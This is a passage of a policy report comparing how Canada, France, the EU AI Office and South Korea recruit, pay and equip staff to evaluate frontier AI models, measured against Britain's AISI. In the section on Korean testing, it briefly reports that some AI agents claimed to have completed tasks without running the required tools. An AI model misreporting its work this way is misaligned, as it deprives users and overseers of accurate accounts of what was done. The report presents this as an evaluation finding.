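Canada therefore employs people with relevant skills outside its AI Safety Institute. Specialists at the cyber centre could probably help evaluate a model's hacking ability, as their British counterparts do for AISI. It is unclear whether the Canadian institute's staff have worked with Mythos or seen what the cyber centre learned from it.

### The partnership with Britain

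Canada and Britain announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024. In July 2025 the Canadian institute and AISI agreed to a C$1 million project to fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The project extended Canada's approach of paying for research.

Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists security standards, information sharing and technical cooperation as areas for joint work. Sensitive reports can pass through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The technical cooperation includes regular exchanges about what frontier models can do and how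 to evaluate them.

The two governments promised only to explore the possibility of staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They didn't specify a number of staff, a starting date or a first model to test. This is a weak commitment more than two years after the first agreement, and it doesn't give Canadian evaluators access to the unreleased models that developers share with AISI.

The statement credits Canada with strengths in research and Britain with expertise in testing. This is a reasonable division of labour, because the leading developers have pushed for government institutes to cooperate so that they don't have to submit their models to each one. Repeating AISI's tests might add little, while better ways to detect sandbagging would help every team. But under this arrangement Canada would depend on AISI for most of its knowledge about unreleased models, and AISI can share only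 what developers and the British government allow.

Staff exchanges could reduce this dependence. A Canadian engineer who spent a year at AISI would learn to build and interpret tests for frontier models, which is hard to learn at a university. But the Canadian institute would need a permanent team for that engineer to return to.

### Grants or salaried evaluators

Grants reach people a government could not hire. A professor with a laboratory, students and a permanent post is unlikely to give them up for a federal job, but may spend part of the year on a funded project. The C$2.4 million that CIFAR awarded in 2025 would have employed 12 evaluators for a year at C$200,000 each. Instead, it supported more than 55 experts, including people from law and the social sciences. The grants may also increase the supply of evaluators, since the programme aims to train students who could later join a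 government team. Some could leave for California, as many Canadian researchers already have.

Grants are much less useful when a developer offers access to a new model at short notice. CIFAR closed its first call for proposals in late February 2025 and announced the winners in June. METR, by comparison, had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5. A standing agreement with Mila or Vector could avoid the wait, but the researchers would still have to put their own work aside when a model arrived.

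Secrecy is another difficulty. CIFAR's programme generally publishes its results and software, but developers that share an unreleased model usually want the details kept secret, and tests for weapons risks may involve classified information. Government employees can more easily accept both restrictions.

University researchers also have too little computing power for some of this work. During a CIFAR webinar that Lowey reported on, Papernot said the federal government's C$2 billion computing programme was "really just keeping us afloat". AISI's staff have an advantage because the institute has priority access to public computing.

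Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the committee that the Canadian institute had a very small budget, no mandate to monitor autonomous agents and no power to act on its findings (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #29 for Science and Research*). He recommended AISI as the best example. He also argued that most leading AI research now takes place in Silicon Valley, often by Canadians earning millions of dollars at OpenAI or Anthropic. He campaigns for stricter regulation, but the gap between the two institutes' budgets supports his comparison. If he is right about where Canadians work, grants to universities in Montreal and Toronto do not reach many of the people with the most relevant experience.

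The Canadian approach is probably better value than a large salaried team for long-term research, but it suits pre-deployment testing poorly because Canada needs at least a few evaluators it can assign to a model the day it arrives. Twenty of them would cost about C$4 million a year at the same rate, or 40% of a year's share of the new C$50 million if that money is spread over five years. Until it has such a team, Canada will depend heavily on AISI, whose own access to models is not guaranteed. If Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI in September 2026, as the Financial Times reported, Canada probably had no government test results for that model either, unless the US center shared its own.

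## Paris: the French evaluation institute and the EU AI Office

Two public bodies can recruit model evaluators from Paris. INESIA, France's national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, is surrounded by one of the EU's largest research communities, but there is little sign that it has a dedicated team for frontier models. The European Union's AI Office is in Brussels, which has no comparable community, but it can hire citizens of all 27 member states. It has more than 20 technical staff, roughly as many as the US center. The number of researchers nearby therefore doesn't alone determine the size of an evaluation team.

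### INESIA and its four members

France announced INESIA in early 2025 as its contribution to the international network of AI safety institutes. The government grouped four existing bodies into the institute without creating a new legal structure, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer the institute. INESIA has no legal personality and can't sign employment contracts, so everyone who works on its projects must be on the payroll of a member body or a ministry.

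ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, leads a project called SEPIA, which catalogues known attacks on AI products and develops penetration tests for outside auditors to run. ANSSI also brought together 250 AI and cyber specialists to rehearse a crisis, as described in its *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*. Inria, the national computer science institute, supplies researchers. LNE, the national measurement laboratory, knows how to design a fair test and estimate its error. PEReN, a group of digital regulation specialists at the economy ministry, helps check software that detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

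INESIA's plan for 2026 and 2027 contains eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA*, and only two come close to AISI's main work. One covers the large-scale risks of advanced models, and the other covers those of AI agents. In both, the members will select research, compare ways to reduce the risks and build test data. Much of the rest is support for regulators, including evaluation tools for the 16 or more French authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act, and one project consists of quarterly meetings. LeMagIT found no public dates for the most important results.

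LeMagIT also argues that outsiders generally have to accept developers' own assessments of the gravest risks, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. This leaves out AISI and the US center, which test for both, but it describes the French government's position fairly well unless one of those teams shares its results.

INESIA's remit is deliberately broad. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, says INESIA differs from other institutes because it works within the AI Act and covers ordinary AI systems as well as advanced ones. He particularly mentions Articles 8 to 15, which set requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A team that has to devise tests for all these systems has less time for frontier models.

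INESIA's members contributed to a report on AI and cyber security for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Inria and LNE also worked with the company Hugging Face and others on a public ranking of language models in French, with questions based on the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. The ranking could help a ministry choose a chatbot, but it gives almost no information about whether a model can break into a network.

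None of INESIA's four members appears to have published how many of its staff work on frontier models, and INESIA does not seem to have announced any pre-deployment test. But the French state already employs many researchers. Inria had a workforce of 2,600, according to its September 2025 job advertisement *Research engineer in AI security for specifying and implementing regulatory compliance tests*. Britain's technology department, by comparison, had one AI researcher in June 2023. Inria could staff a team of METR's size with under 2% of its people. However, many of them work on unrelated subjects such as compilers or computational biology, and academic researchers are hard to reassign.

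### LNE's 1,500 evaluations

LNE has the longest record of the four. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations over more than 15 years, or about 100 a year, on systems for language processing, image processing and robotics. LNE made the claim a little over two years after the release of ChatGPT, so at a steady pace only about 220 of the evaluations would have taken place since that release. The true number may be higher, since demand for testing has grown, but LNE doesn't break the total down by year or type of system.

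Most AI systems of the 2010s did one job, and evaluators could test how reliably a system did what its maker intended. They could compare a transcription program's output with a correct transcript and count the wrong words, or check whether a robot hit the obstacles it had to avoid.

A test for dangerous capabilities measures what a model could help someone do if they intended harm. Nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's abilities, so the result depends on how well the evaluator elicits them. Fifteen years of counting transcription errors gives an evaluator little practice at eliciting abilities.

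LNE's experience is still useful for other parts of the job, such as stating how uncertain a score is. But LNE's 1,500 evaluations, compared with the 40 or so that the US center had completed by May 2026, don't show that France has far more experience with frontier models.

LNE and Inria saw the need for such work early. In May 2024 they agreed to set up a programme called "AI Evaluation", which would include new methods for general-purpose models and a recurring international test campaign, according to LNE's *AI* (2024). Inria launched a research programme of that name in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). If it is the same programme, it took 28 months to start, about as long as AISI took to roughly triple its technical staff.

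### French contracts and money

Inria's programme has €13.5 million, about as much as AISI spends in two months. LaLIST does not give its duration. If Inria spreads the money over four years and uses half of it for researchers who cost €70,000 a year each, it would pay for:

€13.5 million ÷ 4 ÷ 2 ÷ €70,000 ≈ 24 people

The duration, the half and the €70,000 are guesses. Inria also acts as a "programme agency" that coordinates work across French universities and institutes, so many of these people would probably work elsewhere, much as CIFAR's grant holders do in Canada.

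The closest thing to a public INESIA vacancy is a job Inria advertised in September 2025. Inria wanted someone with a doctorate in AI security and advanced knowledge of at least two of three kinds of attack: adversarial inputs, poisoned data or models, and the extraction of confidential information. Someone with those qualifications could also work on AISI's misuse red team. Inria offered a renewable 12-month contract and a salary starting at €2,692, presumably per month before tax, which would be about €32,000 a year. AISI pays its most junior technical recruits at least £65,000 a year, or about €74,000.

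Inria pays more to experienced candidates and gives seven weeks of annual leave plus ten extra days. But the advertised job was in Lyon, some 400 kilometres from Paris, and involved writing technical standards for the AI Act and building tests to check compliance. Inria says a later contract for similar work at INESIA is possible. One advertisement can't represent all four members, and ANSSI and PEReN may well pay better. Still, a young specialist comparing this offer with AISI's, which can include visa sponsorship, would need a strong reason to stay in France.

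### Competition for researchers in Paris

French evaluators also have to turn down jobs at local companies. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had about 1,000 staff in May 2026 and a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Pour le patron de Mistral AI, l'Europe doit soutenir ses pépites*. French AI start-ups raised more than €2.6 billion in 2025, including €1.7 billion raised by Mistral, according to Clubic's *Sommet de Paris sur l'IA* (2026). Mistral's total is about 126 times the budget of Inria's evaluation programme. Mistral spends heavily on data centres, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in what the two can pay researchers, but the difference must still be large.

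Other Paris employers want similar people. After leaving Meta, Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs to build "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings change. Kyutai, a research laboratory, works on AI that speaks and listens. The digital minister also named H Company among France's leading AI companies, according to Public Sénat's *L’adoption de l’IA par nos entreprises est trop lente*.

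American companies train and employ people at their Paris branches. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, spent three years at Google DeepMind's Paris branch before co-founding Mistral in 2023. INESIA's members could likewise hire people who learned to train large models at DeepMind or Mistral, but no one is publicly known to have made that move. It is unclear how Mistral's pay compares with that of the American branches.

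Senior academics are easier to borrow but already have several employers. Jean Ponce, who testified at a parliamentary hearing (Opecst, *Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026), is a professor in both Paris and New York. He is also associate director of a Paris AI institute, president of a start-up and a member of an Inria robotics team. Inria has had some success recruiting well-known researchers. Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, joined its Paris centre through an industrial chair, a post that companies usually help to fund.

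Ponce disputed an earlier parliamentary report's claim that industry dominates AI research. He said this was false in computer vision and robotics, the fields he knows best, but conceded that university laboratories struggle to get the computing power that large language models need. If he is right, fewer people in Paris have worked on frontier models than the city's high research output would suggest.

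According to the minister, France has more than 4,000 AI researchers. If 1% to 5% of them have trained, attacked or evaluated frontier models, the share assumed earlier for other countries, France has roughly 40 to 200 such people. A team of 35 would need between 18% and 88% of them, and Mistral presumably already employs many of them. France may therefore be close to the point where a shortage of local talent actually limits a government, at least one that pays what Inria offered in Lyon.

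Mistral gives French evaluators one advantage by publishing many of its models with open weights, which INESIA's members can download and test without the company's permission. Someone probably should test them, because Mistral came last of nine companies in a 2026 ranking of risk management by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group that campaigns on AI risks, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral replied that the method penalised companies that release open weights. FLI's president said Mistral had also ignored the questionnaire, so part of its low score may reflect missing information.

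### Staff at the AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act. Only a small share of the Office's staff could test a model, because the Office also writes guidelines, supports European AI companies and deals with national regulators.

| Date | Number | People counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Planned staff | Law Society Gazette |
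| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | All staff | Transformer |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 140 | All staff | Pisonero Hernández |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | AI safety unit and compliance unit | Politis |
| 2027 | About 40 more | Planned contract posts in the two units | European Commission |

In 2024 the EU AI Office planned to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. It took about two years to reach that size. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Office hoped in autumn 2025 to add 35 people by the end of the year. That would have brought its staff to at least 160, but months later the Commission still gave the total as "more than 140". The Office probably missed its target or lost people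 as fast as it hired them.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the AI safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit has just over 40 staff, so at least 21 have technical backgrounds. The compliance unit may add a few more, but the two units have 71 people in total, including lawyers, so the Office probably has fewer than 50 technical staff working on enforcement. AISI already had about 90 technical staff out of 250 in August 2025, according to Transformer.

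The 40 new posts will not all go to evaluators. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technologists. Recruitment also depends on budgets that the EU had not yet agreed. If every post is filled and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

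### Pay, passports and waiting

The AI Office's vacancies in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. The top of this range is about three-fifths of AISI's ordinary maximum and almost equal to the minimum the US center advertised that December. EU staff pay little tax, so the offer is better than it looks, and most European academics would consider it good money. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from companies. AISI solved this problem with its technical allowance.

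For 2027 the Commission is offering one-year contracts that can be extended to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two of its official languages and pass a multiple-choice test. The language rule should exclude few French researchers, since they need only English in addition to French. The citizenship rule is a bigger obstacle because, like the American one, it excludes many of the foreigners whom universities and companies have attracted to Paris. Officials also try to balance the 27 nationalities, which Baneth thought was an unwritten political preference.

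The hiring procedure is slow. Candidates who express interest go into a database, which the Commission consults when a post becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to a test or interview, without committing to an offer. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at FLI, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Uuk is not neutral, since FLI wants a stronger AI Office and helps fund Transformer's publisher, but the Commission's description of the procedure supports his account.

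Senior posts have been hard to fill too. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. By late July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The safety unit also had no permanent head in autumn 2025, and it is unclear whether it has one now.

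### Who counts as domestic

The four known technical recruits came from outside Brussels. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Three of the four, including Abate, had worked in Britain, which left the EU in 2020. None is known to have come from a Paris employer, although it is unclear which Google office Möller worked in. Four is a small sample, and the Commission doesn't appear to publish the previous employers of the other staff, some of whom may be national officials on loan.

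If "domestic" means holding an EU passport, all the contract staff are domestic, but only because the Commission may not hire anyone else. Where people worked is therefore the only test of the local-talent theory's second prediction, that staff come mainly from the local city. By that measure, the prediction fails even more clearly for the AI Office than for AISI, which could recruit in London and Oxford.

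The rule also produces some odd results. The AI Office can try to bring a French engineer back to Europe from Anthropic in San Francisco, but it cannot hire a Canadian who has spent ten years at Inria in Paris. Inria's advertisement mentions no nationality requirement and asks for fluent English, so INESIA's members can recruit the Canadian.

The pool of European candidates looks large enough to supply the AI Office with several dozen evaluators, but persuading them to accept the salary, the wait and the move is harder than finding them. Interface, the think tank that mapped AI workers by city, counts over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in Germany. If 1 to 5 per cent of them have frontier experience, as assumed above, that is 170 to 850 people, and the AI Office can also recruit in 26 other countries. Siddhi Pal of Interface nevertheless told Transformer that the pool of European nationals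 with the right expertise was very small. She said many had moved to the United States for higher pay or preferred London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

London attracts the same people. At least two members of the AI Office left for AISI in 2025, while Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office. The known moves are too few to show a trend in AISI's favour, but its higher pay and quicker hiring give it an advantage over Brussels even among EU citizens.

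The AI Office has had long vacancies and missed targets, as the theory predicts for a government without a local research community. But most of the causes that Transformer's interviewees gave would apply in any city. If the office were in Paris with the same salaries and hiring procedure, some recruits would not have to move, but they would still wait months for an offer.

### The power to demand a model

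Developers of new general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Virkkunen told Parliament that from then on developers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. Fines for breaches can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

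AISI has no such power, so it can only ask again if a developer withholds a model. The AI Office could insist, but the law's duties apply only to models on the EU market. The law is therefore better suited to testing models after release than before, and a developer could delay its European launch to avoid scrutiny. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

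A European law may also conflict with an American one. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos, and the company took the model offline until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. An evaluator in Brussels could not have used Mythos during those weeks, even with full legal powers.

INESIA's members have no power to demand access to an American model, so they have to persuade developers to grant it. Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, acknowledged in late 2026 that evaluation depends on developers' willingness to share information such as a model's weights. He wants Inria to develop its own private tests to give developers a reason to talk to it, according to Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau*. This is a sensible plan for an institute without legal powers, and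 AISI got its access in much the same way. But Inria needs experienced evaluators to build tests that developers don't already have.

The AI Office also needs experienced evaluators. It has a legal right to access models without relying on a developer's goodwill, but its staff must know what to ask for. Officials who requested the public version of a model might spend weeks measuring its filters and learn little about its abilities. An experienced evaluator would ask for a version without filters, the logs of its actions and enough computing power for repeated runs, and would notice if the developer's answer left something out.

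Outside specialists can supply some of it. The Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts and support from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Anthropic had voluntarily offered ENISA access to Mythos before the new powers took effect. Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, reports that the agency was testing newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI in September. This is a single report from a small news site, and the Commission does not appear to have confirmed it.

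Inria could also help. It coordinates NoLeFa-84, a project to build a prototype testing facility for the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Its partners are another public body, three small companies and an association of research laboratories. So far the project covers matters such as data quality and robustness, not weapons or loss of control, and it is unclear how much testing of frontier models the Commission pays outsiders to do. But working through Inria would let the AI Office use researchers in Paris or Lyon who would not move to Brussels, including those without an EU passport.

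France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to coordinate their evaluation of advanced models and to strengthen the AI Office's expertise. According to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA*, their declaration specified no projects or funding.

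## Seoul: the Korean AI Safety Institute

South Korea has about as many leading machine-learning researchers as Britain, but in September 2026 its AI Safety Institute had only six people doing technical tests of AI models. The government set up the institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory with about 1,900 researchers, so unlike Britain it had many salaried technical staff from the start. Few of them seem to have become model evaluators, and the Korean institute's budget is about one-fourteenth of AISI's.

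### The office and its director

The Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024, six months after an international AI summit in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Its office is in Pangyo, a technology district in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. The location is convenient for engineers at Kakao and other software companies with offices there, and people who live in Seoul can commute. Most ETRI researchers would have to move or travel a long way, because ETRI's headquarters is in Daejeon, about 140 kilometres from Seoul.

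In June 2024 ETRI's president said he wanted a leading scholar as director and hinted at Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at Naver Cloud, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. The post went instead to Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, according to the same newspaper's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. His term runs until November 2027. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Leadership* describes him as an expert with more than 30 years' experience in security and digital ethics. Someone from Naver might have found it easier to attract engineers who had trained large models, as the UK's AISI hoped Geoffrey Irving would.

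### Planned and actual staff

The government planned to open the institute with ten ETRI employees and some secondees, and to hire about 20 more people from 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Under that plan, the institute would now have at least 30 staff. Neither the institute nor ETRI appears to have published the actual total, the number of people who transferred, or the previous employers of the rest. Kim came from a local university, but no other recruit is publicly known to have come from a university, Naver, LG, Samsung or abroad. The prediction that staff come mainly from the local city therefore cannot be tested here.

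The best staffing figures come from Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party, who obtained them from the science ministry and the institute. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reports that the evaluation office had seven people, six to test models and one to handle law and standards.

Lee's office also compared the Korean institute with its foreign counterparts. The dollar amounts below use the exchange rate implied by the office's figure for Britain.

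| Country | Staff, September 2026 | Planned staff | Budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7, in the evaluation office alone | Not given | 8.9 billion won ($6.5 million) |
| United States | 34 | 80 | 23.2 billion won ($17 million) |
| Japan | 31 | 60 by the end of 2026, 200 in the long term | Over 80 billion won ($59 million) |
| Britain | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Not given | 121.6 billion won ($89 million) |

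The American figure fits the earlier estimate of 20 to 35 staff at the US center. The plan for 80 is harder to believe, because the center's careers page listed no open jobs two days after Kim Dong-won's article appeared.

AISI has at least 17 times as many technical staff as the Korean evaluation office and 14 times the budget, while the two countries have almost the same number of first authors at NeurIPS. Team size here follows money much more closely than it follows the size of the research community. The staff comparison exaggerates the gap, since AISI's technical staff include people who do research other than evaluation, and the Korean institute has other divisions that may employ technical staff too. A rough estimate of its total staff assumes that half the budget pays for people who cost 150 million won (about $110,000) a year each:

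8.9 billion won ÷ 2 ÷ 150 million won ≈ 30 people

Both assumptions are guesses, but the result matches the original plan. Even if all 30 were technical staff, AISI would still have more than three times as many.

The Korean institute's evaluation team is still small, with six evaluators, despite increased funding. In October 2025, Kim said the institute would use a sharp increase in its 2026 funding to expand testing (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). The number of evaluators it had then is unclear, so six may still be an increase.

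### A testing team inside a state laboratory

At the end of 2023 ETRI had about 2,700 employees, including 1,900 researchers, according to MWC Barcelona's *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. The ten it planned to transfer were about 0.5% of those researchers. A transfer is much quicker than an outside appointment because the person already has a contract and a salary. ETRI also has expertise in measurement. It reported in April 2026 that one of its researchers, Jeon Jong-hong, first proposed an international specification for testing the quality and safety of text generators.

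ETRI works on everything from satellite communications to robots. Most of its researchers have probably never attacked a frontier model, and those with the right skills already have other projects. Inria is similar. A laboratory with thousands of employees can supply a testing team quickly only if its managers are willing to give up some of their best AI and security researchers.

Until recently, researchers at state laboratories were harder to reassign to model testing because they had to win outside projects to cover their salaries as well as their research costs. Kim Young-jun (2026), in *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]전략연구사업 비중 40%*, reports that the government is replacing this system with stable funding for salaries and large projects that serve national goals. These strategic projects now make up 40% of ETRI's research. The change should make reassignment easier, since a researcher's salary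 no longer depends on the next contract, but it could also tie researchers more firmly to another national project.

At its fiftieth-anniversary forum in May 2026, ETRI named robot intelligence as the core technology for its next 50 years, according to Money Today's *AI 시대 '최종 병기'는 스스로 성장하는 로봇 지능…ETRI가 이끈다* (2026). As part of this work, it is drafting robot safety rules for developers, which have little to do with testing a language model's ability to break into a network. The Korean institute has to compete for people and attention with a programme that ETRI's president personally backs.

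Outside recruits apply through ETRI's recruitment website, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career*. ETRI doesn't appear to have published a salary for model evaluators, so it is unclear how far its offers fall short of what Korean companies pay. Asia Business Daily reported in 2024 that looser rules for public research institutes would make it easier to hire talented people. But a staff shortage was already apparent when the AI Safety Institute opened, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

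Lee blames the institute's position inside ETRI. He wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act, South Korea's main AI law, to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring. AISI's history only partly supports him, since AISI needed money and flexible pay to grow but did not need legal independence. Control over salaries would probably help the Korean institute recruit, but independence without a larger budget would do little. It could even leave the institute with fewer staff if ETRI became less willing to lend researchers to a separate organisation.

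### Competition for the same researchers

The government funds some of the institute's strongest competition for staff. Its programme to build Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies can adapt, began with five teams. In January 2026 it kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, according to KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển*. Naver passed the technical assessment but had used part of a model from Alibaba, a Chinese company, which conflicted with the programme's aim of relying on Korean technology. The government planned to choose two final teams by the end of the year and support them in developing models to represent the country.

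The programme gives Korean engineers experience of training large models, which evaluation teams badly need. It also gives those engineers a good reason to stay at LG or SK Telecom. Some may become available when their teams lose, but Naver and the other companies can move them to commercial projects.

Companies and universities also want people who can test models. Kakao has an AI safety lead and its own evaluation platform, according to Jung Seung-won's *카카오 경량 언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다*. ZDNet Korea's *고려대 AI보안연구소 출범..."AI보안 세계1위 기여"* reports that Korea University opened an AI security institute in April 2026 with a testing centre and eight founding members. The institute studies jailbreaks and hidden triggers in models, much like AISI's misuse team. Its eight founders outnumber the government's six technical evaluators, although professors also have to teach. The graduate school that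 runs the institute has more than 500 students, so it may eventually supply recruits too.

Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI testing company ThinkforBL, told Kim Dong-won that South Korea had training programmes for AI, semiconductor and security specialists, but no proper programme for people who check whether AI is reliable. His company sells such training, so he has an interest in saying this. Some researchers probably also leave for the United States, but it is unclear how many, or whether they include any former Korean evaluators.

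The government can reach some of these people without hiring them. A consortium of 24 companies and institutions started work with the institute on its opening day. Senior staff from the telecoms company KT, KAIST and Seoul National University attended the launch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. These partners can contribute tests and advice, but like Canada's grant holders, they don't answer to the institute.

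### Duties under the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute. The institute's tasks listed in the law include analysing risks, researching evaluation criteria and methods, developing standards and cooperating with other countries. The institute also supports companies that must manage the risks of very large models. The law sets no quota for tests and gives the institute no power to approve or stop a release. Kim said in November that the institute provides evidence, and that companies and the government decide whether to release or restrict a model.

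Six evaluators are very few to cover cyber attacks, biological risks, safeguards and autonomous agents, though with duties this broad it is hard to say how many would be enough. Kim, the institute's director, is also expanding its work. The institute plans to open a website for public complaints as early as the beginning of 2027. It already checks reports from 80 volunteers and has asked the government for a sealed facility where companies can test models without endangering other networks. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, reports the director's view that the institute can't do every evaluation itself. The director wants specialist companies to cover individual fields, with the institute helping them reach an international standard. This would ease the shortage of government staff only if South Korea has enough specialists outside government.

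### Tests of 42 models

The Korean institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. At an even pace, the whole team had about eight working days per model. METR, with far more staff, had ten working days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. The Korean evaluators could work on several models at once and reuse automated tests, but they would have had little time to investigate a surprising result or draw out a model's full ability.

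The quality of this work is difficult to judge because the institute published only the models' names and the subjects of the tests. Kim had said at the start of 2025 that it would not disclose results, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that people in the industry suspected the institute did not want to expose the gap between Korean and foreign models. The secrecy may also have deterred researchers who wanted to publish their work.

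In June 2026 Kim promised to publish as much as possible unless a developer objected. The first detailed report, written with Singapore's safety institute, tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that performed the task well did not always handle data carefully, and some claimed to have finished work when they had not run the necessary tools. Finding such errors is useful practice for testing frontier models. However, the report replaced the models' names with letters, so readers can't tell which developers' models made these errors.

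### From Korean models to American ones

Testing Korean models helps staff practise some of the skills they would need to test American ones. The Korean institute has assessed models from the national programme and taken part in evaluations before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI systems. Its staff had to agree the terms of a test with an outside organisation, run it and explain the results. Testing in Korean is also useful in itself, because a model can be less safe in Korean than in English, and foreign developers may not have enough Korean speakers to notice.

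Much of the testing by Korean companies looks for harmful or offensive answers. LG's safety test has 226 questions about subjects such as historical distortion and Dokdo, islands that Japan also claims. Its K-EXAONE model scored 96.1, according to Min (2026) in *LG AI연구원, ‘2025 AI 윤리 책무성 보고서’ 발간*. KT and Korea University built 14,135 test items that combine text and images, some about Korean rental fraud, as Asia Today's *KT, 한국사회에 맞는 AI 안정성 평가 기준 개발* reports. Evaluators don't learn from these tests how to get a powerful agent to attack a network. If Korean models are much weaker than American ones, evaluators also have fewer dangerous abilities to find and less practice at finding them.

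The Korean institute is also short of computing power. It uses five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office considers this too little to test models with trillions of parameters properly. If each server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common arrangement, it holds 640 gigabytes. One copy of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, needs about 1,000 gigabytes and would occupy two of the five servers. The shortage matters most for open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic run their closed models on hardware they own or rent.

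South Korea has agreements with all three of the best-known frontier developers. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and one with Anthropic on 18 June, and the Korean institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. OpenAI agreed to share evaluation methods and to run joint tests using the institute's Korean data. Anthropic's agreement covers attacks on AI agents, misuse in Korean and information sharing about cyber threats.

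None of these agreements seems to guarantee access to models before their release. Five months after the last one, Kim still described getting such access as a problem to solve through better evaluation skills, diplomacy and changes to the rules. He said that wanting to evaluate a model does not mean a company will invite you in. The foreign models among the 42 were therefore probably already public when the institute tested them, although it may have had some unannounced early access.

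Kim would like his institute to check American and Chinese AI systems if the two countries ever need a third to do it. He told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, that this was still only a hope and that South Korea would first need frontier technology and stronger evaluation skills. In August he told the British officials who coordinate the international network of evaluation bodies that South Korea would take part in joint tests. The tests could give his six technical evaluators practice with frontier models before the national programme can produce one.

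## Secondments from universities and AI developers

A government that can't hire enough model evaluators can try secondments, in which people work for it for a limited time while keeping their jobs elsewhere. These are easiest to arrange with universities. The main US law on secondments excludes companies, and the routes open to them are poorly suited to testing unreleased models. No developer is publicly known to have seconded a current employee to AISI or the US center.

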